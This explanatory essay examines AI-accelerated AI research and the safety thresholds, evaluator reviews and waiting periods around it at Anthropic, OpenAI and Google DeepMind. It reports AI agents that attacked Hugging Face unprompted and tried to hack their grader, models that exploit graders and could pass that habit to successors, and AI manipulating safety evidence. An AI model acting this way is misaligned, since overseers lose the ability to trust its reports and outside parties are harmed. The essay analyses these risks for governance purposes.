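The simplest danger is that a model gains a harmful ability between safety checks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. If the pace of progress doubled, six months would bring as much progress as a year did before, so a model might learn to help design a biological weapon well before the next report. Anthropic also promises extra analyses of much riskier models, including those it uses only internally, within 30 days of recognising the risk. That may be soon enough at a doubled pace, but in a full explosion, software could double in efficiency several times in 30 days. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes OpenAI's 2023 warning about this extreme case, that a "concentrated burst of capability gains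 could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react".

A flaw in one model's aims could also pass to the next. Suppose a model has learned to get high scores by exploiting graders. If it then writes the graders for its successor, those graders may reward the same habit. If it also runs the safety tests, people may see only good results. Anthropic warns that AI systems inside AI companies could, deliberately or by accident, manipulate both the training of their successors and the evidence about their safety. A flaw could spread this way at any speed of development, as long as AI does much of the work and people miss the flaw, but a faster loop leaves less time to catch it before another model inherits it.

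Current models sometimes pursue goals that nobody gave them. During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei pointed out in September that nobody had asked the agents to do this, and that they also tried to hack the grader scoring them. The incident is good evidence that agents can act on badly flawed aims, but it doesn't show that a model would pass such aims on to the models it helps build.

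Human review is already a small part of the checking. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, about 30,000 agents ran at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. An automated monitor blocked one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total, and a second system flagged one or two transcripts per thousand. Only about 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers. If the number of agents grew tenfold, Anthropic would have to add many more reviewers or trust its monitors more, and a monitor built on a model similar to the agents' might miss the same things they do. This problem comes from the volume of agents' work, so it can arise without an intelligence explosion or a doubling of overall progress.

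Power could also concentrate in whichever company leads. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If a company that was three months ahead doubled its pace while its rival did not, after a year its lead would be worth 15 months of progress at the old rate. That would be a large commercial advantage, but a company would probably need something closer to an intelligence explosion to overpower governments. If every company sped up equally, the leader would stay the same number of months ahead, but each month would represent more progress.

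Anthropic treats its own leadership as part of this risk and recommends that companies with such powerful AI restrict what insiders, including the chief executive, can do with it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's founders will largely run it indefinitely through a special share. Together with the employees, the founders can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company.

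An intelligence explosion would add to the danger of AI by removing the time people would have to notice and correct a mistake. Davidson told Transformer that going slowly matters most when the most extreme risks are emerging. Noah Smith doubts that an explosion would be much more dangerous than the progress already under way. In Noahpinion, he points out that nobody counts AI's leap in mathematics since 2023 as an explosion, and he is right that much of the danger doesn't depend on one.

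### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that automates research. In the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic can reach it in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

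- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in the best extended period it has seen without such help. That period must cover at least three generations of models.
- The automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than extra staff or compute.
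- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

To illustrate a doubling of the rate of progress, Anthropic starts with a year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so their combined effect grows 9-fold. At twice that rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year, because progress compounds. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to achieve this.

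The July version also addresses the possibility that ideas are getting harder to find and AI only keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have halved. Progress would then be twice as fast as without AI but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, since the trend might just continue. This fits its aim of detecting the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it admits has "proven difficult to operationalize". But the decision excludes a situation where a company would already depend on AI for half its progress and human review could fall behind just as easily.

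Anthropic does not have to stop if it crosses the threshold. Its plans for that point include ambitious security research and tests of Claude's aims that examine both the model's internals and its behaviour. They also include an "eyes on everything" system that would log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats from people or AI. Anthropic must also have outsiders review any risk report on such models if redactions in the report would prevent readers from judging its conclusions.

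Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the industry as a whole. It says a company at this level should make a strong argument that neither the best-resourced states nor its own employees could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting this standard alone.

Anthropic used to promise more. Semafor reports that under its earlier policy, the company would stop training a model that reached a threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, partly because executives saw little sense in stopping while competitors "are blazing ahead".

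Anthropic's remaining promise depends on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a model past the threshold, it will delay development until it can make the strong safety argument or no longer has a significant lead. If other companies have such a model or soon will, and all of them can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them. Because the leading companies are only months apart, it may seldom have clear evidence of a long lead. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to its executives.

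### The thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model is "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It is "Critical" if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI promised to tighten security at High and, at Critical, to halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards such a model needs. The test for High closely resembles the poll in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred their newest model to a mid-career engineer's help.

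The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. At the lower level, AI has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates. At the higher level, AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. Both levels call for stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, and for a documented safety argument before the company uses the model widely, even internally.

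OpenAI's threshold, a fivefold speed-up, is much higher than Anthropic's, a doubling, but reaching it would require a halt, whereas reaching Anthropic's requires mostly research, monitoring and review. A company might therefore be more willing to admit that it had reached the lower threshold.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its line

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR objected to the staff survey, and also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

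METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The failure to account for partial automation soon mattered, because by October METR thought Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed while people still directed the research.

The August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR got 1.97 from the figures in the report's private version, so close to 2 that small choices in the analysis could determine whether the estimate falls below it. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed its threshold by mid-July. METR also agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low.

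Anthropic changed its position in the documents for its stock-market listing. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it admitted that this had already occurred, and said it "may imminently meet" its threshold. It also warned that AI could speed up development faster than the company could put safety measures in place, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

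On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment, Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She called the assessment the most important new information about AI risk in a couple of years. Her conclusion is reasonable, but the assessment alone doesn't establish it. METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration relative to a period when Anthropic may have been unusually slow, while the policy requires a doubling of Anthropic's best extended rate. Rodriguez reports that Toby Ord gets only 1.4 from the same scores by treating Mythos as a one-time jump caused by a much larger training run.

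On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic says it does not think that model has met the threshold, though it is uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

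The threshold is more useful as a warning because it counts expectations. Benchmark scores are available only after the research that produced the models, so a company that waited for them would decide too late. But outsiders can't check an expectation as they could a score, and Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic disclosed the decision in an amended filing for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement. Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications".

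### Evaluators, waiting periods and delays

In September Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Altman supported the idea, as ETV Bharat notes, and the voluntary White House accord that leading AI companies signed that month recommends similar steps. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. This work is separate from METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, which the company had arranged earlier.

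Amodei also called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI backed him, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump disagreed. Anthropic had been more guarded in June, when Fortune reported that it favoured a pause only if several leading companies in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions.

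On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that it would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators would also hold back models that passed certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei doesn't specify those levels. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and opposes any broad ban on stricter state laws.

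Anthropic's own waiting period is much shorter. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this almost laughably inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines that a runaway loop takes six more generations of Claude, in which case the waits would total 84 days. The real delay would be even shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Amodei calls the wait a "first small step" and an experiment, so Anthropic may lengthen it or drop it.

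The other measures took more of Anthropic's time and staff. Mathur reports that besides delaying its next model by at least six weeks, the company moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including some team leaders. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The repairs are reassuring, but the number of problems raises doubts about how secure those systems were before.

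These measures are in tension with what Anthropic has told investors. Mowshowitz reads the original filing as saying that "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. He also concluded that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. The November delay partly counters that conclusion, since Anthropic undertook it alone. Anthropic also said in its amended filing of 2 November that it did not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build its successors safely without meaningful human oversight. It therefore seems to want as much self-improvement as people can still supervise, though nobody knows how much that is.

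### Would slowing down help?

Smith thinks slowing AI development would only postpone an intelligence explosion, because if one is possible, AI will eventually reach the level that starts it. Halving the pace might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt could prevent it, and he doesn't believe governments could arrange one, because every advance gives whoever makes it an economic or military advantage. He also expects alignment research to fall behind as soon as an explosion begins, after which superintelligent AI would decide its own aims.

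Amodei had already argued in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for alignment. He conceded that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from current models. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his priorities for the extra time: better monitoring and containment, alignment research, ways to see what happens inside a model, and tests that a clever model can't evade.

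Smith's argument against a delay is strongest if nobody uses the extra time. If flaws pass from one model to the next, the aims of the model that starts the intelligence explosion matter enormously, and researchers have to do all their work on those aims before it begins. Two more years could then help a lot, even if the explosion came anyway. Smith would be right if alignment methods that work on today's models fail on much more capable ones, which researchers can't test directly yet.

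His examples also assume that a slowdown only lengthens the years before an explosion, but a waiting period would still apply during one. Ord's infinite growth requires ever-shorter rounds, which a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would prevent. If each round relied on the newest model, the wait would allow only about four to six rounds a year. Progress could still be dramatic, because each round could bring a larger gain than the last, but people would have at least two months to examine each model before it helped build another. The wait would have to apply to every leading company, including those in China, and inspectors would have to be able to tell which model had done the research.

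### Trusting the evaluators

Outside evaluators help the public only if they can say what they found. METR had to let Anthropic redact anything that was not already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also described in general terms what was missing, such as forecasts for future models, but readers could not see the evidence itself. This became a problem in the dispute over Ord's figure of 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part that Anthropic had not redacted. If so, Ord was criticising METR's argument without being able to read the stronger part of it.

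The public doesn't have to rely entirely on trust. METR published an unwelcome verdict on Anthropic's reasoning in May, which makes it less likely that it simply repeats what the company tells it. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked part of the finding against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. Neither replaces seeing how METR decided that AI caused most of the acceleration.

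Anthropic promises more for risk reports on models past the threshold. If a report has significant redactions, the reviewers must receive a version with nothing removed except where the law or the company's legal rights require it. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their own view of whether the redactions are justified. They still can't reveal confidential details, so readers would get their opinion without all the evidence behind it.

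The government could obtain information that AI companies don't make public. Mowshowitz, in his analysis of METR's report, supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wants the government to receive reports on how much of the research loop AI has taken over, according to *Being Against Handoverism*. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to disclose how much AI speeds up their research. Anthropic promised in May to publish more detailed information about this speedup, as Axios reported, but it still decides which details to release.
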